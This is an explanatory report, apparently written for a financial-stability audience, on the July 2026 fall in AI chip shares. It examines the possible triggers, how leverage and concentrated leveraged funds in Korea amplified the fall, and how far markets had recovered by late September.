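### IBM's record fall

IBM's shares had their largest one-day fall on record on Tuesday 14 July. They lost 25% after weak preliminary results for the second quarter, according to Deutscher (2026), in *IBM shares plummet 25% on weak preliminary earnings*. IBM is a famous technology company and the timing fits, but that isn't enough to show that its fall was part of the wider fall in AI shares.

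IBM mostly sells software, consulting and large computers to businesses, and it isn't in the chip index. Its warning could have been good news for chipmakers if customers were moving money from IBM's products into AI hardware. If customers were instead cutting spending on all technology, the warning would have been bad news for chipmakers too.

IBM's results didn't start a sell-off in chip shares. Investors in Seoul had the first chance to respond, because their market opened a few hours after New York closed on Tuesday, and the Kospi rose 6.2% on Wednesday. Its steepest fall of the week had come on Monday, before the results. The fall in IBM's shares is best treated as a separate event. It probably made investors more nervous about the earnings season, but there is little sign of that in chip prices.

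### Interest rates

ABC News listed the prospect of higher American interest rates among the causes, alongside profit-taking and doubts about AI spending. But American inflation cooled in the week of 13 July, which should have made a rate rise less urgent, and chip shares still lost a tenth of their value. On Thursday 16 July, Sandisk fell 12.6%, while the yield on ten-year US government bonds, a common starting point for discount rates, rose only from 4.55% to 4.56%. In the example above, an increase of the same size in the discount rate, from 8% to 8.01%, lowers the price by a third of one percent.

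Higher rates should also hurt most companies to some degree, yet nearly three out of four shares in the S&P 500 rose that Thursday. Good company results explain some of the gains. But investors who thought the whole market was overvalued would be unlikely to have sold AI shares and bought a healthcare company and a haulier, both of which rose by 8% or more.

Over a longer period, the ten-year yield had risen by 0.59 percentage points, from 3.97% before the war with Iran began in late February to 4.56% in mid-July. A rise of that size in the discount rate would reduce the value of the share in the example by 16%. But chip shares had their best quarter on record while most of that rise was under way, so if rates caused the fall, investors must have ignored them for months and then reacted all at once.

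South Korea is a partial exception. The Bank of Korea raised interest rates on 16 July for the first time since 2023, and AsiaOne reported that the increase weighed on Korean shares, which fell 6.4%. The rate rise may well have contributed to that day's fall, but it came three days after the Kospi's larger fall and twelve days before the crash of 28 July.

### War and oil

Several reports blamed geopolitical tension, usually near the end of a list of causes. International Business Times' *Nasdaq Sinks 1% to 26,003 as Chip Stocks Slide Again* (2026) cited it alongside valuations, and Lee said tensions in the Middle East were already weighing on the Korean market. Expensive oil affects interest rates, and it also hurts South Korea directly because the country imports nearly all its oil.

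Oil was probably not the main worry behind the fall on Monday 13 July, although the United States had carried out new strikes on Iran the day before. SK Hynix, a memory maker, fell much further than the Kospi. Worry about oil should have hit companies that use more of it, such as airlines and refineries, harder.

Neither oil nor interest rates can have set off the last and steepest part of the decline. The United States and Iran paused their fighting over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, and oil fell by about 5%. Bonds rose as investors became less worried about inflation. Oil fell by more than 1% again on 28 July, according to Associated Press' *South Korea’s Kospi index sinks more than 10% on heavy selling* (2026). The Kospi had its largest fall of the month that same day.

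### Nvidia, OpenAI and the Ohio data centre

On Sunday 26 July the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee roughly $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI data centre in southern Ohio. Reuters repeated the report but couldn't immediately verify it (*Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $250 billion financing*, 2026). SoftBank's energy subsidiary was developing the site, which would need 10 gigawatts of power and cost more than $500 billion, including the chips.

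The guarantee would cover the data centre's lease and debt. Nvidia was separately discussing up to $350 billion of financing for OpenAI's chip purchases, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The companies expected to finish the first phase, about 0.8 gigawatts or 8% of the planned total, in 2028.

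A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing as long as OpenAI pays its bills. OpenAI would be most likely to miss a payment if demand for AI disappointed, and Nvidia would then have to cover OpenAI's debts while selling fewer chips. The talks also suggested that lenders wanted more security than OpenAI could offer alone. If so, some of the demand for Nvidia's chips depended on Nvidia's willingness to guarantee OpenAI's debts.

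Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that critics called the arrangement circular. But it would also let OpenAI control its own data centre instead of renting from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and it would secure demand for Nvidia's chips for years. A supplier that is confident in a customer can also profit from financing it.

On Monday 27 July, the first trading day after the report, Nvidia fell nearly 5% while the chip index lost 2.23%. Nvidia had held up better than most chip shares all month, so its larger fall that day is fairly strong evidence that the report caused it.

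The link to memory makers is less direct. SK Hynix supplies Nvidia with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly, so it would suffer if Nvidia sold fewer chips. Its American shares closed that Monday at $143.02, below the $149 the company had sold them for earlier in the month. But Sandisk, which had no part in the Ohio talks, fell 11%, more than twice as much as Nvidia.

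### Chinese memory makers

Also that Monday, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) debuted on the Shanghai stock exchange. Its shares rose by about 470%, according to a headline in The Straits Times. A company with a high share price can raise money cheaply to build more factories. More factories would increase the supply of memory chips and lower their prices, threatening the profits that had made Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron so valuable.

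The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026) listed two related worries. Apple had been lobbying the US government to let it use Chinese-made chips in some products, and Chinese firms were reportedly making progress with their own lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. On 2 July, StockStory had already mentioned Apple's talks with two Chinese suppliers.

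The lithography report is the easiest of these to test. The Dutch company ASML is the world's leading maker of lithography machines, so Chinese rivals would threaten it first. Its shares fell 2.9% on 28 July, about a fifth as much as SK Hynix's.

CXMT's debut is a better explanation, because memory makers had the largest losses. But CXMT makes DRAM, and on 28 July Kioxia and Sandisk, which make NAND, fell much further than Micron, which competes directly with CXMT. Investors may have feared Chinese competition in every kind of memory, or they may have been selling memory shares indiscriminately.

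Seoul's exchange was also open for nearly all of CXMT's first day of trading, and the report about Nvidia was public by about the time the exchange opened that morning. Korean investors therefore had most of Monday to react to both. The Kospi still ended the day near its 16 July level and crashed only the next morning. The main change overnight was the fall in New York.

It seems more likely that many Korean investors were reacting to other investors than that they needed a day to work out what the news meant. Kang Jin-hyuk, an analyst at Shinhan Securities, described a change in mood, telling Lee that investors had returned to old concerns about AI investment and Chinese competition.

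### One trigger or several?

The evidence supports several triggers in sequence, none large enough to explain the whole fall. It is strongest for two narrow links, between K3 and the shares of rival AI developers and between the Ohio report and Nvidia's shares. Doubts about AI spending are the most likely common cause. They were present from the first days of July, they fit the early losses at equipment makers, and most of the later news gave investors more reason to doubt. Interest rates and the war mattered much less, except perhaps on single days in Seoul.

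High prices made all of this more damaging. Shares had risen so steeply that investors had to expect several more years of rapid growth to justify holding them, and a little news was enough to make some investors less sure. The same news might have drawn little notice a year earlier, when prices were much lower.

News about AI does not easily explain the rebound. Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix each rose by more than a quarter on 31 July. By then CXMT was listed in Shanghai and anyone could download K3, so the threat from China was no smaller than it had been on Tuesday. A reassuring result or announcement could have justified some recovery, but it is hard to think of one that would make a company of Samsung's size worth a quarter more in a day. Much of the selling earlier that week probably had little to do with what investors thought Samsung would earn.

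## Did borrowing and concentration make the fall worse?

Borrowing almost certainly deepened the July fall in South Korea and probably did so in New York, but how much is hard to estimate. Funds that double the daily moves of Samsung and SK Hynix had to cut their exposure after every drop. On 30 July, a day before the Kospi's record rebound, a large American hedge fund gave up its shares under pressure from its lenders. Samsung and SK Hynix also made up so much of the Kospi that a fall in their shares could halt trading across the whole exchange.

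### What the Bank found in June

Leverage means using borrowed money or derivatives to hold a position larger than one's own funds. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) noted a "substantial increase" in leverage in share markets since December. The Bank published the record on 7 July, after the first two steep falls in chip shares.

One group of borrowers was hedge funds, which borrow cash and securities from divisions of banks called prime brokers. According to the Bank of England's July report, hedge funds' share-related balances with prime brokers had grown by about 40% in a year to a record. Part of that growth may reflect higher share prices. The report also found that hedge funds had concentrated their positions in sectors such as semiconductors, but this finding was based on market intelligence, which is weaker evidence than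 the supervisory information behind the 40% figure.

Individual investors were the main holders of leveraged funds, which aim to deliver a multiple of the daily return on a share or index. American leveraged share funds held about $200 billion, a little over 1% of the $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded funds. The committee worried about them despite their small size because they have to sell when prices fall. It was also concerned about momentum investors, who buy shares because they have been rising and so tend to sell when prices fall.

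On 14 July, the day after the Kospi fell almost 9%, Governor Bailey told members of Parliament that leverage had grown at both hedge funds and exchange-traded funds, and that banks were exposed because they ultimately supply the cash (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He preferred to limit leverage through rules for markets rather than rules for banks, but the Bank's first ideas had met a mixed response.

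Stephen Blyth, an external member of the FPC, favoured larger haircuts on loans against bonds. A haircut is the difference between the value of the collateral and the amount a lender will lend against it. With a 10% haircut, $100 of bonds secures a loan of $90, so an investor can hold bonds worth at most ten times their own money. That limit disappears if there is no haircut, because the loan can then cover the full value of the bonds.

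### From a margin call to a forced sale

Suppose an investor has $100, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. The lender requires the investor's own money to make up at least 40% of the holding. If the shares fall 20%, they are worth $160. The debt is still $100, so the investor's own money has shrunk to $60, or 37.5% of the holding.

The lender then makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. An investor without spare cash has to sell $10 of shares and repay $10 of debt, which leaves $60 of their own money in a holding of $150. If the price then falls another 10%, half as much as the first fall, the investor has to sell another $22.50 of shares, more than twice as much as before.

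The higher an investor's leverage, the more shares they must sell after a fall to restore it. With fourfold leverage, an investor with $100 borrows $300 to hold $400 of shares. A 10% fall cuts the holding to $360 and the investor's own money to $60, so leverage rises to six. To bring it back to four, the investor must sell $120 of shares, a third of what is left. A 25% fall from the original $400 would wipe out the investor's own money.

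If buyers are scarce, these sales lower the price and set off margin calls for other investors. When many funds hold the same shares, they reach their limits at about the same time. Some also sell unrelated shares to raise cash, which can spread the fall to companies that the original news didn't affect.

Prime brokers have their own reason to act quickly when a fund gets into trouble, because the last bank to sell the collateral gets the worst price. Semafor recalled that slow-moving lenders learned this in 2021 from the collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily to buy shares in a few companies. Goldman Sachs, a large prime broker, can see its clients' trades and changing positions almost in real time. But a big fund usually borrows from several banks, and each bank sees only its own dealings with the fund.

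Short-selling can add to the pressure on prices. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. Traders who suspect that a fund will soon have to sell can profit by selling short first. But they have to buy the shares back eventually, which supports the price, and they face margin calls if it rises. When many traders are short, their buying can make a rebound sharper.

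### Why leveraged funds sell after a fall

A leveraged fund has to adjust its exposure by the end of each day to keep its promised multiple. The size of the trade is:

assets × L × (L − 1) × return

Here, assets are the fund's own assets at the start of the day, L is its multiple, and the return is the day's change in the index or share. A negative result means the fund must sell.

A twofold fund with $100 million of assets has $200 million of exposure. If the index falls 10%, the fund loses $20 million, which cuts its exposure to $180 million and its assets to $80 million. It now needs only $160 million of exposure, twice its assets, so it must sell $20 million. The formula gives the same answer: $100 million × 2 × 1 × −10% = −$20 million.

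An inverse fund, which rises when the index falls, also has to sell after a fall. For a fund that delivers the opposite of the index's daily return, L is −1, and −1 × −2 is also 2. It therefore makes the same trade as a twofold fund of the same size, and the two funds' trades add together.

New money can offset the selling. If investors put $10 million into the twofold fund after the 10% fall, its assets rise to $90 million and it needs $180 million of exposure, which it already has. AMRO, a research organisation that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, notes that investors in leveraged funds often buy after falls. It says the evidence is mixed on whether the funds make markets more volatile.

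The trades matter most when they are in a single share. AMRO estimates that American leveraged funds trade about $50 billion a day to rebalance, roughly four times the level of early 2026. That is equivalent to only about 1.6% of trading in S&P 500 futures. Funds with twofold leverage and $200 billion in assets would trade $50 billion under the formula only if prices moved by 12.5% in a day, so the estimate must reflect higher multiples, inverse funds or unusually volatile days.

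Daily rebalancing is also costly for investors who hold through large swings. From 28 to 31 July, three daily falls and a one-day rise of nearly 30% left SK Hynix about 5% lower. A fund that delivered exactly twice each day's return would have lost about 19% before fees.

### Two companies and half of an index

South Korea's first leveraged funds tied to single shares began trading on 27 May, less than four weeks before the Kospi peaked. All 16 were linked to Samsung or SK Hynix, and AMRO counts two of them as inverse funds. Their assets grew from about 4.9 trillion won to a peak of about 16 trillion (a little over $10 billion) within a month, according to Korea Exchange figures in 金融界's *56万亿韩元灰飞烟灭，超32万账户遭强平！* (2026).

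At that peak size, a 10% fall in both shares would have forced the funds to cut their exposure by about 3.2 trillion won in a day. Their actual trades in late July were probably smaller for each percentage point of decline, because the funds had already lost much of their value. Their combined assets stayed below 1% of the two companies' market value, but on the busiest days they accounted for around 40% of all Kospi trading, AMRO reported.

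Similar funds in Hong Kong grew more than twentyfold in the first half of the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Bank of Korea flags chipmaker-linked derivatives*. Many leveraged funds get their exposure through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays them the return on a share. The bank protects itself by holding the share or a related derivative, so when a fund in Hong Kong reduces its swap after a fall, the bank may sell SK Hynix shares in Seoul.

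Samsung and SK Hynix made up more than half of the Kospi, 金融界 reported. On 28 July they fell by about 14% on average. If they made up half of the index, they accounted for about seven percentage points of that day's 10.84% fall, and the remaining companies, most of which have little to do with AI, fell by nearly 8% on average. Investors selling whatever they could to raise cash would explain the fall in those companies better than Chinese memory chips or an Ohio data centre, although general alarm about the Korean economy could have had much the same effect.

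The two companies' weight in the Kospi also affected trading halts. Under the Korea Exchange's rules, an 8% fall in the index that lasts a minute stops all share trading for 20 minutes. A 16% fall in both Samsung and SK Hynix shares can trigger this circuit breaker even if no other share moves. A milder measure, the sidecar, suspends computer-driven trading in baskets of shares for five minutes after a large move in index futures. On 13 July the exchange imposed a temporary halt in the morning and a circuit breaker in the afternoon, and several of the new leveraged funds sank to record lows, according to TechNews 科技新報's *韓股槓桿 ETF 重挫，金融界籲加強投資人保護機制* (2026).

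A trading halt gives buyers time to look for bargains and borrowers time to find cash. But it can encourage investors to sell before it begins, and it doesn't cancel a margin call or a leveraged fund's need to rebalance by the close. On 28 July the Kospi closed nearly three percentage points below the level that triggers a halt. On 29 July it fell by at least another four percentage points after trading resumed, then recovered part of the loss. The halts didn't end the selling, though the falls might have been worse without them.

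### What the Korean figures show

Korean investors' margin loans stood at 39.4 trillion won shortly before the fall, up fivefold in a year, according to Herald Business' *Margin financing balance reaches 39.4 trillion won, up fivefold in a year*. By 24 July investors had cut these loans to 32.67 trillion won, more than 15% below the peak a month earlier, according to Korea Financial Investment Association data in 每日经济新闻's *韩股又崩了！SK海力士跌逾14%，三星电子跌超13%* (2026).

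This is good evidence that investors were reducing their borrowing, but it doesn't show how many were forced to. Share prices had also fallen proportionally further than the loans, with the Kospi about a quarter below its record by 27 July. If the shares behind the loans fell as far as the index, the remaining borrowers owed more relative to their holdings just before the 28 July crash than they had at the peak.

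Figures on forced sales are more direct but cover only part of the market. Korean investors can buy shares with a partial payment and pay the rest within two trading days. If they don't, the broker sells the shares. 김 (2026) reported in *4258억은 예고편?* that brokers sold 451.9 billion won of shares this way between 1 and 13 July. They had sold 425.8 billion of that by 10 July, leaving 26.1 billion for Monday 13 July, about half the daily average of the previous eight sessions. These forced sales therefore did little to cause Monday's fall. They usually come a few days after a fall and add to the next one.

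Brokers' forced sales were also small compared with the leveraged funds' trades. When the funds were at their peak, a 10% fall would have required them to sell about seven times as much in one day as brokers sold over nine sessions because of unpaid purchases. In early June, forced sales had reached their highest level in nearly three years, according to *KOSPI rout pushes forced stock sales to highest level* (Jun, 2026), but the Kospi still reached a record less than two weeks later.

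최 (2026), in *'2배 ETF' 후폭풍…1000억 반대매매 6번 중 5번이 상장 이후*, counted six times when forced sales reached 100 billion won, five of them after the new leveraged funds were listed. This suggests the funds may have contributed, but they were listed just before the market became much more volatile, and large price falls would have caused more forced sales anyway.

Some widely repeated figures deserve less trust. 每日经济新闻 reported that brokers had completely liquidated between 320,000 and 360,000 accounts by 13 July, citing official Korean statistics without naming an agency. It put forced sales at 344.2 billion won, about a quarter less than 김's total for the same dates. These figures imply average forced sales of about one million won per account, well below the price of a single SK Hynix share. Many small accounts could explain such a low average, but it makes the figures harder to trust.

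The Bank of Korea warned on 5 July, before the worst of the fall, that the new leveraged funds could make the market more volatile, as Lee (2026) reported in *BOK joins warnings over Samsung, SK hynix leveraged ETFs*. By 17 July regulators had frozen new launches and tripled margin requirements for individual investors, according to International Business Times' *AI Stock Losses Prompt Crackdown On Leveraged ETFs In South Korea* (2026). They also brought forward a stricter minimum deposit from August to 31 July, but the market had already reached its low on 30 July.

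### The hedge fund that had to sell

The best-documented forced seller was Situational Awareness, an American hedge fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Borrowed money helped it gain 439% after fees in the first half of 2026, according to *Anatomy of a Margin Call*, an analysis of press reports by the market-data firm SpotGamma. Its core holdings, including Micron, Sandisk and CoreWeave, then lost between 27% and 54% in July.

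The fund began selling some of its shares as it faced "a barrage of margin calls", Fortune (2026) reported. In the last week of July, its prime brokers at Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were seeking buyers for its holdings, SpotGamma reported. On 30 July Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of the fund's publicly traded positions in a single deal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later demanded information from banks about the fund's trading, though such an inquiry does not imply wrongdoing.

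The chip index and the Kospi both had their lowest closes just before news of the sale broke. Chip shares in New York rallied on the news, and the Kospi gained 17.91% the next day. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, written for the broker Interactive Brokers, attributed the New York rally to the removal of a forced seller. That was a trader's inference, and the largest technology companies also tend to report results around then. But the sale explains the sudden recovery better than any news about memory chips does.

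The fund's holdings also help explain why Sandisk fell so far in the last burst of selling, although the news had little direct bearing on the company. Sandisk was one of the fund's main positions, so rival traders had good reason to sell it first.

SpotGamma put the fund's portfolio at $20 billion, less than 1% of the $2.2 trillion that the companies in the chip index lost in July. A seller of that size could not have caused the whole fall directly, but it could have moved prices a good deal for a few days, because buyers tend to wait when they know someone has to sell.

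Leveraged funds probably exaggerated the rebound as well. They have to add exposure after a rise and cut it after a fall, so a twofold SK Hynix fund with one trillion won of assets had to add about 600 billion won of exposure when the share rose by 29.95%. The record rise came straight after a crash, as one would expect if forced trading had pushed prices too far in each direction.

### How much did leverage add?

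The Bank of Korea found in September that the surge of money into leveraged funds had widened price swings, according to *한은 "레버리지 ETF 투자 급증, 주가 변동성 확대"* (한, 2026). Hedgeweek's account of the same report adds that foreign hedge funds built large leveraged positions in Korean chipmakers and unwound them during the July fall. The Bank of Korea named Situational Awareness as an example and cited reports that the fund had used leverage of up to four times. The bank also blamed the market's concentration in chipmakers and portfolio changes by other foreign investors.

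An earlier Bank of Korea study found that shocks in leveraged funds spread to the Korean indices they tracked, and that share indices became more volatile as the funds grew, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Bank of Korea Says "Leverage ETFs Increased Stock Index Volatility"*. Those funds tracked broad indices, so the effect of funds tied to a single share could well be larger. Analysts at JPMorgan went further than the central bank, 金融界 reported. They thought that worries about company fundamentals started the fall, leveraged funds then amplified it step by step, and finally hedge funds rushed to unwind their positions.

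Charlie McElligott of the investment bank Nomura had already warned in June, before the fall, that leveraged funds were amplifying price swings in Korea, according to Herald Business. But none of this shows how much of the effect came from leverage and how much from the news.

Kioxia's fall is the best reason for caution about blaming the Korean leveraged funds, which held none of its shares. The Japanese memory maker lost half its value in the month to 28 July, at least as much as SK Hynix had lost from its June price by the end of that week. Investors must have had other strong reasons to sell memory makers, or borrowing must have worsened the fall in Tokyo too. Taiwan's market fell less than Seoul's on 29 July, and its eight leveraged and inverse funds mainly tracked indices in May, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange. But Taiwan is a weaker comparison because its largest company makes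 processors, and processor makers' shares held up better than memory makers' all month.

Bailey returned to the subject of leveraged funds in late August, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. He warned G20 governments that the funds could worsen a market fall, according to International Business Times UK's *Andrew Bailey Warns G20 That Retail Investors Buying Leveraged ETFs Could Worsen* (2026). Glow (2026), in *Friday Facts*, questioned whether the danger was real. His doubt was reasonable for funds spread across a broad index, since their trades are small compared with the market, but the Korean funds were much more concentrated.

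The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* found that vulnerabilities the FPC had already identified had amplified some market moves since July, with limited spillovers between markets. That period includes the July fall. The report's overall summary mentions repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings, but doesn't name the July fall or link it to leverage. The report is more specific about French government bonds, where market intelligence suggested that hedge funds had helped to push up yields by reducing their leverage.

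## How far did the fall spread, and how far had markets recovered by late September?

The July fall in AI shares hit markets in Seoul, Tokyo and Taipei hard but barely moved the main American indices. Chip shares in New York fell 29% from their June record, while banks, transport companies and retailers did well. The Nasdaq Composite set a new record on 22 September, but the Kospi had regained only about 42% of its loss at its last close before the Bank of England's committee met on 25 September.

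### Rotation in New York

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, closed at a record of about 52,900 on 2 July, the second day of the chip index's first steep fall. Apple's shares rose 5%, which helped the Dow, after a report that the company had told suppliers to prepare ten million foldable iPhones. All three main American indices ended the week higher, according to *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days as investors hunted new winners* (Constantin, 2026).

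Constantin described a rotation from the companies that build AI infrastructure to the companies that sell it, mainly makers of business software. In a rotation, chip investors accept lower prices to sell their shares, and buyers of other shares pay higher prices. Money does not move out of one group of shares and into the other overall, because every share sold has a buyer.

An index can stay level despite a deep fall in one sector if other shares rise enough. Suppose an index stands at 100 and chip shares make up 15% of it. If they lost a fifth of their value, the index would lose three points. A rise of about 3.5% in the other 85% would offset that loss.

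The S&P 500 lost around half a percent in the second half of July, from a close of 7,533.77 on 16 July to about 7,500 at the end of the month. Over the same two weeks, the chip index fell another 12% before its late rebound.

The steep fall in AI shares did not drag the whole S&P 500 down, even though AI companies make up about half of the index on the Bank's figures, because the losses were concentrated in memory makers, equipment makers and other suppliers. Nvidia, the most valuable company in the index, rose in July, and so did Broadcom. Investors also moved some money from one kind of AI share to another. On 27 July, when the chip index lost 2.23%, Microsoft gained 1.9% and Walmart 2.1%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends mixed as investors focus on tech earnings* (2026).

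Nvidia's size could also make the market look worse than it was. On 16 July the S&P 500 fell 0.5% even though most of its companies rose, and AsiaOne reported that Nvidia's 2.4% fall pulled the index down most. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (2026) reported in *费城半导体指数跌入熊市，日本股王一个月腰斩* that the S&P 500's financial companies closed at a record for the second day running. An index of American transport companies was up more than 30% for the year.

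Some investors found this reassuring. David Royal, chief investment officer of the financial firm Thrivent, told Yicai (第一财经) that it was healthy for gains to spread to more industries. Chip shares also have steep falls more often than the wider market. Over the previous ten years, the chip index had fallen by more than 20% six times and the S&P 500 twice.

But the rest of the market had good news in July, which helped offset the losses in chip shares. A weak jobs report at the start of the month made a rise in American interest rates look less likely, and many large companies then reported better profits than analysts had expected.

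### When shares stop offsetting each other

An index's volatility, the typical size of its daily moves, depends on how its shares move together as well as on how much each one moves. For an index with two parts, the formula is:

σ² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ is the volatility of the index, σ₁ and σ₂ are the volatilities of the two parts, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. The correlation, ρ, runs from −1, when the parts always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together.

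Suppose each part makes up half of the index and has a daily volatility of 2%. The index's volatility is also 2% if the correlation between the parts is 1, but only 1% if it is −0.5. The index can therefore become twice as volatile if investors start selling everything at once, even though no single share has.

In July the chip index's 60-day volatility reached its highest level since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, 金融界 reported. In the previous twenty years, only the pandemic and the global financial crisis had produced anything similar. American investors who held the whole market noticed little of this because their other shares often rose when chip shares fell.

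Korean investors who had spread their money across the Seoul market still took large losses on 28 July, because the Kospi's other companies fell steeply too. They lost less than they would have by holding only Samsung and SK Hynix.

### Other countries, bonds and Britain

On 16 July, shares fell 2.8% in Tokyo and 1.8% in Shanghai, and also fell across much of Europe, AsiaOne reported. Hong Kong's main index rose 1.3%, helped by Alibaba, whose AI model Apple planned to use in China. By late July the heaviest losses were in markets with large chipmakers, such as South Korea and Japan.

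A fall in shares becomes more dangerous when it affects borrowers. Lenders may then demand a wider credit spread, the extra interest a company pays compared with a government. Nervous investors also tend to buy government bonds, which pushes yields down. The yield on ten-year US government bonds barely changed on 16 July, so there was no obvious sign that investors were rushing to buy them. But this is weak evidence, because it covers only one day and inflation worries were pushing yields up, which could have offset the effect of any such buying.

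The Bank of England's November report found that "spillovers across markets have been limited" since its July report, a period that includes most of the fall in AI shares. If spillovers were limited over the whole period, they can't have been very large in July. But the finding spans more than four months and several shocks, including a rise in French government bond yields, so it doesn't measure the effect of the fall in chip shares alone.

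The report found that the market for gilts, which are UK government bonds, had functioned well. The gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell gilts, which dealers widen when they fear being stuck with bonds they can't sell, stayed within historical norms. British shares were less directly exposed to the fall because UK indices hold few AI companies.

The Bank was less comfortable about risky credit, including private credit (loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks). It listed risky credit, high share prices and government debt among the remaining vulnerabilities.

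### The arithmetic of recovery

Because a recovery starts from a lower price, the gain needed to undo a loss of d is larger than d:

1 ÷ (1 − d) − 1

The chip index lost 21% in July. A loss of that size takes a price from 100 to 79, and it then has to rise by about 27% to get back to 100. The gain required grows faster than the loss. The chip index fell 29% from its peak to its low, and recovering that takes a gain of 41%. The Kospi fell 39%, which takes a gain of 63% to recover, and SK Hynix fell about 47%, which takes about 89%.

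The Kospi closed at 7,080.92 on 23 September, the last trading day before the Chuseok holiday (Lee, 2026, *Investors turn cautious ahead of Chuseok, limiting KOSPI gains to 0.9%*). It had risen 27% from its July low of 5,593.56, regaining 1,487 of the 3,521 points it had lost, or 42%. It was still 22% below its record.

### Where prices stood on 25 September

The table shows closing levels. The end-of-July figures for the American indices are estimates based on the August closes and monthly gains reported in Business Standard's *US stocks edge higher in August, Nasdaq rises 3% in the month* (2026). The late-September figures for the Kospi and Samsung are from the 23rd.

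| Index or share | 31 July | 31 August | 25 September | Compared with earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | about 25,600 | 26,370.89 | 27,068.72 | New record on 22 September |
| S&P 500 | about 7,500 | 7,686.14 | 7,743.41 | Close to its record |
| Dow | about 52,500 | 53,185.90 | 51,828.62 | At least 3% below |
| Kospi | about 6,595 | – | 7,080.92 | 22% below |
| Samsung | just over 254,000 won | – | about 285,500 won | about 17% below |

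Investors had sought safety in the Dow in early July, but by late September it was about 2% below its 2 July level, while the Nasdaq was near its record. July's rotation had partly reversed. Holloway (2026) reported in *The Weekly Close* that chip shares surged and software shares sank in the week to 25 September.

The American recovery was also narrow. On 25 September, three companies in the S&P 500 reached new highs and 31 reached new lows, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher as investors buy AI stocks; Microsoft rallies* (2026). The Nasdaq had 54 new highs and 175 new lows. Meta had risen about 13% that week after a strong reception for its Muse AI agent. Meta is so large that a gain of that size can lift a whole index.

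A record for the Nasdaq is therefore weak evidence that chip shares had recovered. The two-day rally at the end of July recovered only about a fifth of the chip index's loss, leaving the index to rise another 30% to reach its June record. *美股收盘* (界面新闻, 2026) reports that the index gained 3.14% on 17 September, but it would take many such daily gains to close a 30% gap.

American chipmakers also started from very different points. Micron's shares had to rise 41% from the end of July to return to their price at the end of June. Nvidia's shares, which had risen in July, had much less to recover.

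Samsung closed at 274,000 won on 21 September, according to Park (2026) in *KOSPI regains 7,000 as Samsung Electronics shares surge on record chip exports*. It rose 0.91% on the 22nd and, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) in *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นเกาหลีใต้*, 3.25% on the 23rd. That put it at about 285,500 won. By then it had regained roughly three-fifths of its losses since 18 June, a better recovery than the Kospi's.

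SK Hynix had further to recover. Its shares passed 2.5 million won on 17 June (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI hits record closing high as SK hynix extends rally*) and fell to about 1.32 million won on 30 July. They rebounded to 1,718,000 won the next day, recovering about a third of the loss, but would still have had to rise another 46% to reach 2.5 million won again.

The recovery almost certainly hadn't spread to the wider Korean market by late September. If SK Hynix made up a fifth of the Kospi at the end of July, a 46% rise in its price would have lifted the index by about 9% even if every other share had stood still. The Kospi rose by only 7% between 31 July and 23 September, and part of that rise came from Samsung.

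### What lifted prices?

The end of forced selling best explains the first jump in prices, and higher expected profits best explain the slower gains that followed. Interest rates mostly worked against the recovery.

The Kospi gained about 1,002 points on 31 July, the day after the hedge fund Situational Awareness sold most of its publicly traded positions. That was two-thirds of what the index had regained by 23 September, and the other third took almost eight weeks.

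Buying also mattered, but many investors bought too early. Funds that hold Korean chip shares took in $6.4 billion in the week to 17 July, and similar Taiwanese funds took in $2.8 billion, according to Citi figures in 第一财经, but prices still fell much further. In the last week of July, individual investors put a record $12 billion into chip-share funds, a quarter of all the money that flowed into exchange-traded funds over five days, although chip funds held only 1% of the industry's assets.

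One of the most popular choices that week was a fund that triples the daily moves of chip shares, so some investors were taking on new leverage while others were being forced to reduce it.

The effect of company results is harder to separate from that of the end of forced selling because both came at the same time. In the last week of July, Amazon and Microsoft repeated their plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI over the next year, much of it on chips. This gave investors a good reason to buy chip shares. But The Straits Times reported that heavy AI spending at Alphabet and Tesla had frightened investors a week earlier. Similar news had opposite effects, so the results probably weren't enough to cause the rebound on their own.

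The evidence that profits affected share prices is better for September. On the 21st, South Korea's customs agency reported chip exports of $34.12 billion for the first 20 days of the month, about 3.6 times as much as a year earlier. Chips made up nearly half of the country's exports. Samsung's shares rose 4.98% that day, three times as much as the Kospi. The news came before the rise and lifted a company that stood to benefit directly, though American chip shares had also been rising.

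Export figures measure price times quantity, so if a memory maker ships the same number of chips at twice the price, its exports double. The September figure therefore showed that memory makers were still earning a great deal, but not whether those earnings would last, which was the doubt behind July's fall.

Analysts were also becoming more optimistic. In the week of 25 September the S&P 500 traded at just under 19 times expected earnings, its lowest ratio since 2023. The index was close to its record, so expected earnings must have risen faster than prices. The Straits Times attributed much of the recent increase in expected earnings to large companies linked to AI.

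Interest rates rose, so they don't explain the recovery. The yield on ten-year American government bonds climbed from 4.56% in mid-July to 5.196% on 25 September, after reaching its highest level in 19 years. In the earlier example of a $100 share whose cash flow grows by 5% a year, raising the discount rate by that much would cut the price by about 18%. By 25 September, futures prices implied a 66% chance that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would raise rates in October.

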